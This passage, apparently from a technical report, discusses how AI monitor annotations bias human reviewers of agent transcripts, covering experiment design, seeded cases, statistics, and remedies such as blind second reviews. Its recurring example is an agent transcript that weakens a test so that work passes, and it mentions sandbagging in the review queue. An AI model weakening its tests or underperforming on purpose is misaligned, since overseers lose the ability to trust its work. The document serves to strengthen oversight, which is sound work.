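- **Verdict.** The reviewer confirms or dismisses a problem. The FDA recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit decision like this one and collecting finer ratings immediately afterwards. Confirming and dismissing should take equal effort, because extra work on one side changes how much evidence people demand.
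- **Severity.** Reviewers who agree that a problem exists may still move their severity rating towards the one on the screen, and the verdict alone would not reveal it.
- **Passages cited.** Someone who confirms the payment transcript because of step 140 has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, and has still missed the weakened test. Bernstein's radiologists did not have to point to the cancer, so the researchers couldn't be certain that they had looked at the right spot. The experimenters need to decide beforehand which steps count as a correct citation.
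- **Confidence.** A scale from 0 to 100 shows whether wrong annotations make people more certain of wrong verdicts. It also allows the experimenters to calculate the AUC, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off.
- **Time.** The form should count only the time when the transcript is active on the screen.
- **Parts opened.** A log of the steps on the screen can help to separate overlooked problems from dismissed ones, but only if the tool displays a few steps at a time, in every arm.

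After the experiment, the people who develop the monitor should not have access to the transcripts. The FDA recommends a "firewall" between test cases and developers, a log of who has had access, and a limit on how often anyone reuses a case. Otherwise a later monitor may do well on the test because its developers have adjusted it to those 72 transcripts.

This experiment differs from live review in three ways that could affect the results. A third of its transcripts contain a problem, against perhaps 3% in a real queue, and the FDA warns that readers who notice such a difference may change how they read. The reviewers' verdicts also have no consequences. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists agreed with false alarms more often when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's record (86% against 81%), even though they knew that no patient was involved. Real consequences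 could have a larger effect. Finally, two days are too short to show how reviewers change over months, and Jain and colleagues found that the effect of the same assistance changed as raters gained practice. A company has to experiment on its live queue to measure any of these effects.

### Hiding annotations at random

The simplest live experiment is to hide the annotations on a random share of flagged transcripts, say one in ten, and compare the verdicts with those on the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent from Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random subset of bail hearings, a judge received a computer-generated recommendation on whether to demand cash bail. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when it was available and 69.9% of the time when it wasn't. The recommendations didn't measurably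 improve the decisions.

In both court and transcript review, the decision determines what anyone finds out later. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it. If a reviewer dismisses a flag, nobody investigates, and a missed problem stays unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment partly solves this by revealing the difference in errors between the two conditions, though not how many errors people make in either one.

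To see why, take the earlier example of 1,000 flags, 600 of them real, and hide the annotations on half. Each half then contains about 300 real problems, though the company doesn't know that number. Suppose reviewers behave as they did in that example:

| Annotations | Real problems confirmed | False alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 270 | 20 |
| Visible | 291 | 80 |

The company investigates every confirmed flag and so learns all four figures. If each half contains R real problems, where R is unknown, reviewers missed R − 270 without annotations and R − 291 with annotations. Whatever R is, reviewers missed 21 fewer problems with annotations, but they also confirmed 60 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wasted investigation.

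The calculation depends on the investigators judging each confirmed flag correctly. They must not see the annotations either, because the monitor's label may sway them as it swayed the reviewers. Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly assume that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the judge's decision.

Even when the screen hides the annotations, a queue that puts high-severity cases first or gives them shorter deadlines reveals the severity label. A computer should randomly choose which transcripts have their annotations hidden, since reviewers or managers would be tempted to choose only easy ones. Because these are real cases, a second reviewer should read those transcripts with the annotations visible before the company closes them. If one transcript in ten has its annotations hidden, the second review adds about 10% to the reviewing work.

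This design can't measure the effect of the flag, because reviewers know that every transcript in their queue was flagged. It also can't show how reviewers would perform if the company abolished annotations. People who rely on annotations for nine transcripts out of ten may be out of practice on the tenth, or may read it with special care because they recognise it as a test. The company also never learns which dismissed transcripts contained a problem, so it can't work out the total number of problems reviewers missed.

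### Seeded transcripts

Airports measure how often screeners miss threats by planting fake ones. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of the bags a screener inspects. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. A company can similarly mix planted transcripts into its review queue. After the reviewer submits a verdict on a planted transcript, the system should close the case before anyone starts a real investigation.

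The method works reasonably well for comparing people. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). Screeners who found more of these were also more likely to catch auditors who tried to smuggle real weapons or bombs in their bags.

Judging an individual reviewer takes many seeds, however. The researchers calculated reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences instead of luck. Reliability reached 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, after about 100 projections per screener, and 0.9 after an average of 481. If 3% of the transcripts in a queue are seeds, a reviewer sees 100 seeds only after about 3,300 transcripts, or 550 hours at ten minutes each. A company can learn about its reviewers as a group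 much sooner by pooling their results.

Unlike the hidden-annotation design, seeded transcripts can show how often reviewers miss problems that the monitor left unmarked. The payment transcript would make a good seed as it stands, with a false label on step 140 and no mark on the problem at step 61. If some reviewers receive it with the annotations and others without, as part of their ordinary work, the difference in the share who find the known problem at step 61 measures the bias on that transcript.

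But the seeds have to be convincing. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of projected threats looked artificial or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. Screeners who notice such signs may learn to look for them instead of for weapons. Seeded transcripts can have similar giveaways, such as a customer who doesn't exist or a date that doesn't fit, so the company should check whether experienced reviewers can tell them from real ones before using them.

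Seeds can also become too easy over time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate rose over four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they began to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They had no usable figures on false alarms because the system gave only a total count of the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A company can avoid that gap by seeding harmless transcripts as well.

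Seeding also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If a company added 15 transcripts with planted problems to the earlier queue of 515 flagged transcripts, 16 of which contained sandbagging, the share with a problem would nearly double, from 3.1% to 5.8%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only a tenth of the displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the improvement was greater for the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays.

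That is welcome if the aim is to keep reviewers alert, but it means they will do better on seeds than they would in an unseeded queue. Buser's screeners also found a larger share of the projected threats than of the auditors' real ones. A company should therefore use seeds to compare reviewers, periods or ways of displaying annotations, and should not report the hit rate as the share of real misconduct its reviewers catch. Reviewers may also become worse at noticing anything that doesn't resemble the seeds, and no set of seeds can include a kind of misbehaviour nobody at the company has thought of.

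## Sample size and statistical analysis

A company planning this experiment first has to decide what to estimate, because that determines how many reviewers it needs. Four quantities matter, all in percentage points and all relative to verdicts on bare transcripts:

- **The gain from correct annotations:** how many more problems reviewers find when the monitor has marked them.
- **The loss from false labels:** how many more harmless transcripts reviewers confirm when the monitor has labelled them as misconduct.
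- **The loss from missing marks:** how many fewer problems reviewers find when the monitor has left them unmarked.
- **The net effect in the live queue.**

The experiment measures the first three directly. The fourth has to be calculated, because the experimenters chose how many annotations would be wrong. In the earlier queue of 1,000 flags, 600 were real. Suppose the monitor marked the right passage in 540 of those 600 and flagged the other 60 for the wrong reason. If the gain is 8 points and the loss from missing marks is 15, reviewers find 43 more of the 540 and 9 fewer of the 60, a net gain of 34. If the loss from false labels is 12 points, they also confirm 48 more of the 400 harmless transcripts. This calculation is the break-even formula with false alarms added.

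Every harmless transcript in the live queue has a false label, because the monitor flagged it, but only a quarter of the harmless transcripts in an annotated block of the experiment have one. The experiment's raw average is therefore a poor guide to the live queue. The 60 transcripts flagged for the wrong reason also contain both mistakes, so the version of the annotations that combines the two gives the best estimate of the loss on those transcripts.

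### Why one average effect is not enough

If correct marks raise detection by 5 points on three-quarters of the problems and missing marks lower it by 15 points on the rest, the average effect is zero. A company that tested only the average would conclude that annotations make no difference. Something similar happened in the aneurysm experiment, where Kim and colleagues report the same overall specificity, 0.79, with and without the software, although the false marks had clearly misled the novices.

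A mixed-effects logistic model keeps the effects apart. For transcripts that contain a problem, it is

log-odds(reviewer i finds the problem in transcript j) = β₀ + β₁ × correct + β₂ × false + β₃ × missing + uᵢ + wⱼ

Each of the three words equals 1 if the reviewer saw that version of the annotations and 0 otherwise, so all three are 0 for a bare transcript. The coefficient β₃ is the effect of a missing mark compared with no annotations. The term uᵢ allows for some reviewers being better than others, and wⱼ for some transcripts being harder. The model treats both as random draws from bell curves because the company wants the results to apply to future reviewers and transcripts too. Harmless transcripts need a similar model without the "missing" term, and the arm in which reviewers see annotations after a first verdict needs its own coefficients.

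The coefficients are in log-odds, which are hard to interpret. A β₃ of −0.65 corresponds to a fall from 70% to 55% in the share of problems a reviewer finds, but for a reviewer who would have found 90%, it corresponds to a fall to only about 82%. Analysts should convert the results into percentage points by averaging the model's predictions over the reviewers and transcripts.

Jain and colleagues used a model of this kind for their fact-checking experiments. They added a term for whether the AI was right and let the effect of each format depend on it. This let them find the harm from showing reasoning and verdicts, which the average accuracy had hidden. Their model allowed for differences between raters but not between sentences. That probably mattered little with 280 sentences, but it could matter a lot with 24 transcripts. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More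 Than One Random Factor* that ignoring either source of variation produces too many false positives, so researchers report effects that may disappear with new material.

### How many reviewers

Suppose that reviewers find 70% of problems on bare transcripts, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 55% when the mark is missing. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If every reading were independent, each arm would need

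n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160 readings

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the standard bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

But 20 readings by one person give the company less information than one reading by each of 20 people, because a skilled reviewer tends to find most of the problems and a weak one tends to miss them. If the correlation between two readings by the same reviewer is 0.1, the company has to multiply the number of readings by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. That raises the number of readings from 160 to 464, which takes 24 reviewers per arm.

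If only 2% of transcripts contained an unmarked problem, reviewers in each arm would have to read about 23,000 transcripts to produce 464 readings of transcripts with such a problem. At ten minutes each, that would take almost 3,900 hours per arm, so researchers add extra problems to their test sets. For example, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a set of 500 cases, half of them malignant, for 17 radiologists in Singapore.

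These figures assume that each reviewer works in one arm. In the three-arm protocol, every reviewer works in all of them, so differences in skill between reviewers cancel out. On the other hand, each reviewer sees only two missing marks in the arm with annotations from the start, compared with eight problems on bare transcripts. With the same correlation, the variance of one reviewer's difference between the two is roughly

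0.9 × (0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 8 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 2) = 0.135

and the number of reviewers is 7.85 × 0.135 ÷ 0.15², or about 47. Since the rotation requires a multiple of 24, the company would recruit 48.

Kim and colleagues did not account for this kind of dependence. They calculated that they needed 208 readings and collected 360, but all 360 came from nine people looking at 20 scans.

### Why more reviewers can't replace more transcripts

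The estimate of 48 reviewers also assumes that a missing mark does the same harm on every transcript. In practice, it might do none where the weakened test is obvious and a lot where the edit looks routine. Rotating the versions cancels out differences in how hard the transcripts are, but not differences in how much the annotations matter. If the loss averages 15 points and varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 20, the experiment's power is approximately:

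| Reviewers | All read the same 72 transcripts | Each group of 24 reads its own 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 61% | 70% |
| 72 | 71% | 86% |
| 120 | 81% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 96% | 100% |

With a single set of 24 problems, power never reaches 100%, because even a million reviewers would show only how missing marks affect those problems. With 8 problems, power could not exceed about 56%. Judd and colleagues point out that researchers often overlook this limit. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people or objects for them to judge.

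For tasks where each response is burdensome, they advise giving different groups different material. Seventy-two reviewers split across three sets of transcripts would give more statistical power than 120 reviewing one set, though the company would have to prepare 216 transcripts with known answers. The FDA's remark that a fully crossed design is the most powerful applies when the number of cases is fixed, whereas here the reviewers' time is scarcer than the transcripts.

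Simulation can replace the approximate calculations above. The analyst invents 72 reviewers of varying skill and susceptibility and transcripts of varying difficulty, and uses the model to generate a verdict for every reading in the design. The analyst then treats these verdicts as real data and tests whether the loss from missing marks is significant. After many repetitions of this process, the power is the share in which the loss is significant. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend at least 1,000 repetitions, which is enough to estimate a power of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

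One of their examples shows that a study can have many readings and still have low statistical power. Twenty people, half of them native English speakers, each decide whether 100 strings of letters are words. This gives 2,000 answers, but the simulated experiment detects the difference between the two groups only 16.7% of the time because each group has just ten people.

The result depends on the invented values, so the analyst should try a range of them. Published effects are often too large, so Kumle and colleagues suggest simulating the smallest effect worth finding instead. The analyst should also simulate a loss of zero to check that the analysis gives a significant result only about 5% of the time, which it may not do in a small experiment. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites a finding that even simple logistic models of this type needed at least 50 groups of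 50 observations for reliable estimates. The protocol has only 24 problem transcripts per reviewer, well below the 50 observations per group in that finding.

### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

Radiologists have a standard method for experiments in which several people judge many scans, called multi-reader multi-case analysis. In the version by Obuchowski and Rockette, the analyst calculates an accuracy score for each reader in each condition, usually the AUC, and models it as

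score = overall mean + effect of the condition + effect of the reader + reader's own response to the condition + error

The errors are correlated because the readers judged the same scans, and the method estimates those correlations from the data. A significant result in this analysis should hold for similar readers and scans, not only for those in the experiment.

In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) work through an example based on five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan. To detect a difference in AUC of 0.05 with 80% power, a new study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers and advise that studies with fewer limit their conclusions to the readers they tested. A company with three reviewers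 could therefore find out whether the monitor's annotations bias those three, but not whether they would bias reviewers it hires later.

This method suits the 0-to-100 confidence ratings, but it should be the secondary analysis here. Radiology studies typically have 25 to 100 cases with disease and as many without, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, while each reviewer in the protocol judges only 8 problem transcripts and 16 harmless ones per arm. An AUC for the whole arm would again mix correct, false and missing annotations. Using both methods is common. For example, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* applied Obuchowski and Rockette's method to the AUC and mixed models to sensitivity and specificity.

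### Right verdict, wrong passage

Imagine that 100 reviewers read the payment transcript bare and another 100 read it with the original annotations, which mark step 140 but not step 61:

| Reviewers who | Bare transcript | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Cite step 61 | 50 | 30 |
| Confirm only because of step 140 | 10 | 40 |
| Dismiss the transcript | 40 | 30 |

The annotations raised sensitivity from 60% to 70% when only verdicts were scored, but they lowered the share of reviewers who found the real problem from 50% to 30%.

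Scoring by location prevents this mistake. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) describes a form in which a detection counts only if the reader also places the lesion within an acceptable distance of its true position. A transcript can contain several problems, so the free-response version fits better. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025) explain in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* that readers mark as many suspicious places as they like and give each a confidence score. The analyst compares the marks with the known lesions and calculates the share of lesions found. The analyst can count false alarms as the share of healthy patients with at least one mark. For transcripts, these measures would be the share of known problems that reviewers cited and the share of harmless transcripts in which they cited anything.

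The acceptable distance can change the result considerably. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, when readers correctly detected a mass in dense breast tissue after seeing the image for a quarter of a second, they located it 11% of the time by a strict standard and 20% by a more generous one, where chance was 9%. In the payment transcript, a reviewer might cite step 61 or the later step where the weakened test passes, and the scoring rule should probably accept both.

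### Separating d′ from the cut-off

A loss on unmarked problems can come from a lower d′ or from a stricter cut-off. To distinguish these, the analyst has to compare unmarked problems with unmarked harmless transcripts from the same arm. The figures in this example are invented:

| Transcripts | Problems confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 70% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
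| Unmarked, if only the cut-off moves | 55% | 8% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Unmarked, if reviewers tell cases apart less well | 55% | 16% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The same comparison between correctly marked problems and falsely labelled harmless transcripts shows what a label does. A single regression can estimate both quantities if it uses the bell curve instead of log-odds:

z(share confirmed) = −c + d′ × T

where T is ½ for problems and −½ for harmless transcripts. The analyst then lets c and d′ differ between bare, marked and unmarked transcripts. This analysis should use verdicts, since harmless transcripts have no correct passage to cite.

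Each reviewer also needs their own cut-off in the model. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) notes that readers differ in how aggressively they report findings, and that the same reader can vary too. Pooling verdicts from reviewers with different cut-offs makes them look less skilled than they are. For example, two reviewers might both have a d′ of 2, but one has a cut-off of −1 and the other +1. On average, they confirm 74% of problems and 26% of harmless cases, which gives a d′ of only 1.3.

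The AUC doesn't always avoid this difficulty, though it is supposed to. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports that when researchers limited how many women the radiologists could recall, the AUC, sensitivity and specificity changed significantly, but the share of lesions located did not.

### Preregistration and null results

These choices give the company many chances to find the answer it prefers. With six independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 26%. Before anyone reads a transcript, the experimenters should record one main comparison, such as the loss from missing marks when the annotations are visible from the start. The FDA asks device makers to fix their hypotheses, scoring rules and criteria for success in advance, and to name an alternative analysis in case the first one's assumptions fail. The company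 should also record the smallest loss it would act on and how it will handle reviewers who drop out.

A non-significant result doesn't show that annotations are harmless. Suppose 72 reviewers with three sets of transcripts show a loss of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 14, so the experiment has ruled out very little. Recalculating power from the observed effect would not help because, as Kumle and colleagues explain, it adds no information beyond the p-value.

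To show that annotations are acceptably safe, the company needs a noninferiority test, which determines whether the data rule out a loss larger than some limit. A stricter limit requires more readings. Ruling out a loss of more than 5 points takes about 1,040 independent readings per arm if the true loss is zero, while 160 per arm can detect a loss of 15 points.

Measuring how much correct annotations help reviewers makes a null result easier to interpret. If correct annotations did not help reviewers find more problems, the reviewers may have ignored them, and the lack of harm in the experiment would be weak evidence about reviewers who use annotations.

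## Review procedures that reduce the bias, and what they cost

Most remedies for the bias either delay the annotations or add a reader who never sees them. Nearly all require extra reading time. Different remedies address different errors, so a company should decide whether it is more concerned about false confirmations or overlooked problems before choosing one.

### A verdict before the annotations

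The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record a verdict on the transcript before they see the annotations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two related ones with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested answers with short explanations, and it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the verdict-first design, people answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second design, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

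The three designs did about equally well. On meals the AI got wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. Accuracy fell to 8% when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately and to 27% with the three designs, so the designs prevented a little under half of the drop. Across all meals, however, people scored 57% with the three designs and 56% with immediate suggestions, so people using the designs probably also rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

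People found the three designs more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could be chance. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Professionals behaved similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, the 11 veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for the 8 who gave a provisional verdict before seeing it. The gap was only two points for critical findings. Among findings on which experts usually agree, the group that gave a verdict first was more accurate where the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate where it was right (94% against 96%).

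The veterinary radiologists who gave their verdicts before seeing the AI's rarely changed them. They revised 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Pesapane's breast radiologists switched from a correct first verdict to a wrong recommendation in 34% of cases. One possible reason for the difference is that the veterinary radiologists had 33 findings to judge on each X-ray and were reluctant to revisit them.

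Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's marks may do little to help reviewers catch what the AI left unmarked. Kunar's volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when they judged the image before seeing the boxes, but the improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. Where there was no box, the order made no clear difference. Where the box was right, judging first raised the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%, and the volunteers' second look lasted only half a second on average. Kunar also cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of the image on a first pass when they knew that marks would follow. American radiologists have long had to read the image before seeing CAD's marks, yet CAD brought no measurable benefit in Lehman's study.

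A version that takes less work sends only disagreements back for a second look. In Gao, Monroe and colleagues' *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a Duolingo project, annotators labelled short texts for what they reveal about the speaker, such as age group or diet, before anyone considered a model's answer. A senior expert then checked a random sample and some of the texts where model and annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues chose this order partly because of Schroeder's results, but did not compare it with any other. The model still had some influence on the annotators because it had helped to draft their guidelines. A monitor could influence blind reviewers in the same way if its categories became the options on the review form.

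The two groups of veterinary radiologists took almost the same time, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray. Review times are unlikely to be so close for transcripts, because a radiologist looks at the whole X-ray in either case, while a reviewer who would have gone straight to step 140 now has to read 212 steps.

### Marks on request

Another way to delay the marks is to show each one only when the reader asks about that spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a Dutch group's test of this method on a workstation where readers clicked on regions that looked suspicious. If the software had a mark there, it displayed the mark with a malignancy score and kept the others hidden. Four radiologists and five other trained readers judged 120 cases, including 40 cancers that the original screening had missed. At false-alarm rates of up to 10%, they located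 an average of 25.1% of the cancers unaided and 34.8% with marks on request. Reading time hardly changed, at about 85 seconds per case.

The readers never saw half of the software's false marks because they never clicked in those places. They also never clicked on 12% of its correct marks, and this procedure does not correct those misses.

Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, compared computer marks shown on request with ordinary prompts, using 12 readers and 200 cases. Their measure of accuracy, which required readers to locate the cancer, rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with marks on request and did not change with prompts. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, readers found 73 of the 80 cancers with marks on request and 67 with prompts, but the prompts came without malignancy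 scores. The missing scores may explain part of the difference.

Kunar's result was less favourable, with people missing more cancers when the boxes were optional, but her procedure was different. Her volunteers could call up all the boxes after a first verdict, and mostly didn't, whereas the Dutch readers got an answer to a specific doubt while they were still deciding. Cancers were also much more common in the Dutch sets, at 33% and 40% of cases, than in Kunar's, at 10%.

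A reviewer who wondered about the edited test at step 61 of a transcript could click on it to see what the monitor had found there. The click could show a relevant passage without a verdict, the format that did best in the DeepMind experiments. But this only helps with steps the reviewer reads, and people skip far more of a transcript than of a mammogram. If the monitor found nothing at step 61, the empty result may also reassure the reviewer.

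The first Dutch experiment also tested a formula that averaged the software's suspicion score for a region with the score each reader gave without the software. This raised the share of cancers located to 32.9%, almost as much as marks on request did. For the four radiologists, a very small group, it did better (32.7% against 29.3%). A company could combine reviewers' blind ratings with the monitor's score in the same way, and the monitor's score couldn't sway reviewers because they wouldn't see it. The company would need transcripts with known answers to set the weights, and the formula can't recover a problem that the reviewer didn't report.

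### A lower marking threshold

If the monitor leaves fewer problems unmarked, reviewers have fewer to overlook. Developers can do this by lowering the score at which the monitor marks a passage, but it will then make more false marks too. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, for example, researchers set the detection software to mark about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, with 2.5 false marks per case. Software set this way can still miss many difficult cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software made 2.8 marks per case but marked only 16 of the 31 cancers, all of which earlier screening had missed.

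The earlier example of 1,000 passages shows what a company might gain. There, the monitor marked 80 of the 100 problems and 90 of the 900 harmless passages. In the bell-curve model, the same monitor with a lower threshold could mark 90 problems and 180 harmless passages. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who reads everything and adjusts perfectly to the marks would get these results:

| Outcome | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
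|---|---|---|
| Problems left unmarked | 20 | 10 |
| Passages marked in total | 170 | 270 |
| Problems the reviewer finds | 87 | 89 |
| Harmless passages wrongly confirmed | 99 | 119 |

The reviewer finds two more problems, raises 20 more false alarms and has 100 more marks to check. The gain is small because a missing mark is now stronger evidence that a passage is harmless, so the reviewer misses more of the ten problems that are still unmarked. Mammograms with many marks also took longer to read in the Nottingham experiment (34 seconds against 25). In Zheng's study, extra false marks made radiologists worse at searching the unmarked areas, and a similar effect here could cancel the gain.

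Changing the threshold doesn't help with problems the monitor can't detect. If the monitor scores weakened tests like any other edit, a threshold low enough to mark step 61 will also mark most of the other edits in the run.

### A second reviewer who works blind

A blind second reader adds the most work of any remedy, and screening programmes have tried it on the largest scale. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read independently. The second radiologist's recalls raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. That is about 1,200 extra readings and six or seven extra false alarms for each additional cancer found.

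Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader makes some difference. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records from 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres, some of which hid the first decision. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if the decision was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible. When the first reader cleared her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time in both conditions. Seeing a colleague's decision seems to cause commission errors here, but not the omission errors that a missing AI mark can cause.

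In these centres, third readers or panels settled disagreements. If the second reader copies the first reader's mistaken recall, there is no disagreement, so nobody else reviews the case. With blind second readers, 22.1% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% when second readers were not blind, and sensitivity was the same. However, the centres chose their own procedure, and first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, so part of the improvement probably has another cause. Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch programme without third readers, where sensitivity was 83% when second readers were blind and 76% when they were not.

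The earlier queue of 1,000 flags, 600 of them real, shows why the second reviewer should not see the annotations. Blind reviewers there accepted 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones, and annotated reviewers 97% and 40%. Suppose that two people read each flag, a third settles disagreements, and their mistakes are independent:

| Who reads | Real flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Readings |
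|---|---|---|---|
| One annotated reviewer | 582 | 160 | 1,000 |
| One annotated and one blind, with a blind third | 591 | 33 | 2,242 |
| Two annotated, with an annotated third | 598 | 141 | 2,227 |

Adding a second and third reviewer removes four-fifths of the false confirmations if they can't see the AI annotations, but about an eighth if they can, for almost the same work. The estimate of an eighth is optimistic, because a plausible explanation tends to mislead every reviewer about the same flags. Neither arrangement finds problems in transcripts that the monitor never flagged.

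### Assigned reading of unmarked stretches

A company that can't afford a full second reading could assign a partial one. Before the marks appear, the reviewer would read, say, 40 consecutive steps without them and report whether anything is wrong. In the payment transcript, this would take about two minutes, and a randomly chosen stretch would include step 61 about one time in five.

Nobody seems to have tested what happens when reviewers are assigned a random stretch of each transcript to read. In the closest experiment, a radiologist searched only the unmarked areas and still found fewer abnormalities when marks were visible elsewhere, which is a good reason to hide the marks during the assigned reading. A reviewer who reads one random stretch can easily miss a problem elsewhere in that transcript, but over hundreds of transcripts, reviewers can estimate how often the monitor leaves problems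 unmarked.

The tool could also choose steps by type, such as every edit to a test file. That rule would always select step 61, but to write it, someone would have to think of weakened tests in advance.

### Warnings and training

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. A company's internal monitor may well fall outside the high-risk categories, but warning reviewers about the bias is still tempting because it takes almost no time or money.

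Making people aware of the problem has done little on its own in experiments. Kunar told her volunteers that some cancers would have no box and others would lie outside it, but they over-relied on the boxes in every condition. The warnings in the DeepMind experiments and the videos about the pitfalls of medical AI worked no better. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which checklists, pauses and other measures used at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases did. Kunar, however, recommends courses on cognitive bias for mammogram readers and cites evidence from other fields that such training works.

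Practice with the aid may be more useful than a lecture about it. In the first Dutch experiment, the readers who were not radiologists practised on 60 cases and located 14 percentage points more of the cancers when they could request marks. The radiologists practised on 10 to 30 cases and gained 4 points, and one of them did worse with the marks. The groups also differed in profession, so this is only weak evidence that the extra practice helped. But practice with feedback can teach a reviewer which kinds of flags to trust, which a general warning can't. For example, a reviewer might learn that a monitor is usually wrong when it flags encoded commands and usually right when it flags copied credentials. Seeded transcripts are suitable for this practice because their correct answers are known.

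### A second AI in place of the second human

A second model could read every flagged transcript for a fraction of the cost of a person, but it can be biased too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts added a note saying that the text was a revision and giving it an earlier score, which was drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades changed most, by 0.71 points, and GPT-4.1's changed by 0.41. The effect was weakest for code review, the task most like reading an agent's transcript. The word "revision" may have caused some of the change, and all eight models are more than a year old.

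The researchers also had GPT-4.1 check messaging campaigns for compliance with a company's rules. Among 222 campaigns that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. In a separate set, the model judged 167 campaigns correctly without a label, but got 17 of those wrong when shown a planted wrong label. An instruction to ignore the earlier label prevented the loss of accuracy in that set, but a similar instruction didn't reduce the shift in a test with numerical grades. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't reliably help in either test.

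Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt where possible. This is easier with a model than with a person, who can often guess from the queue that the monitor flagged a transcript. A pipeline with several automated layers should give each layer only the transcript, at least until that layer has recorded its own verdict.

A second model that hasn't seen the first one's annotations still makes many of the same mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence than that of a human who hasn't seen them. The second model is more useful for choosing which transcripts people read. When the two models disagree about a transcript, at least one of them is wrong, and a human reading is likely to be worth the time.

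### A budget for 500 transcripts a week

Suppose that a team can read 500 transcripts a week and that its monitor has the same accuracy as in the earlier example. The monitor reads 30,000 transcripts a week and flags 300, of which 180 contain a real problem. It misses another 59 problems among the 29,700 transcripts it doesn't flag. The team could divide its time like this:

| Type of review | Readings a week |
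|---|---|
| Annotated review of every flag | 300 |
| Blind second review of flags chosen at random | 60 |
| Blind third review where the first two disagree | 15 |
| Blind review of unflagged transcripts | 125 |

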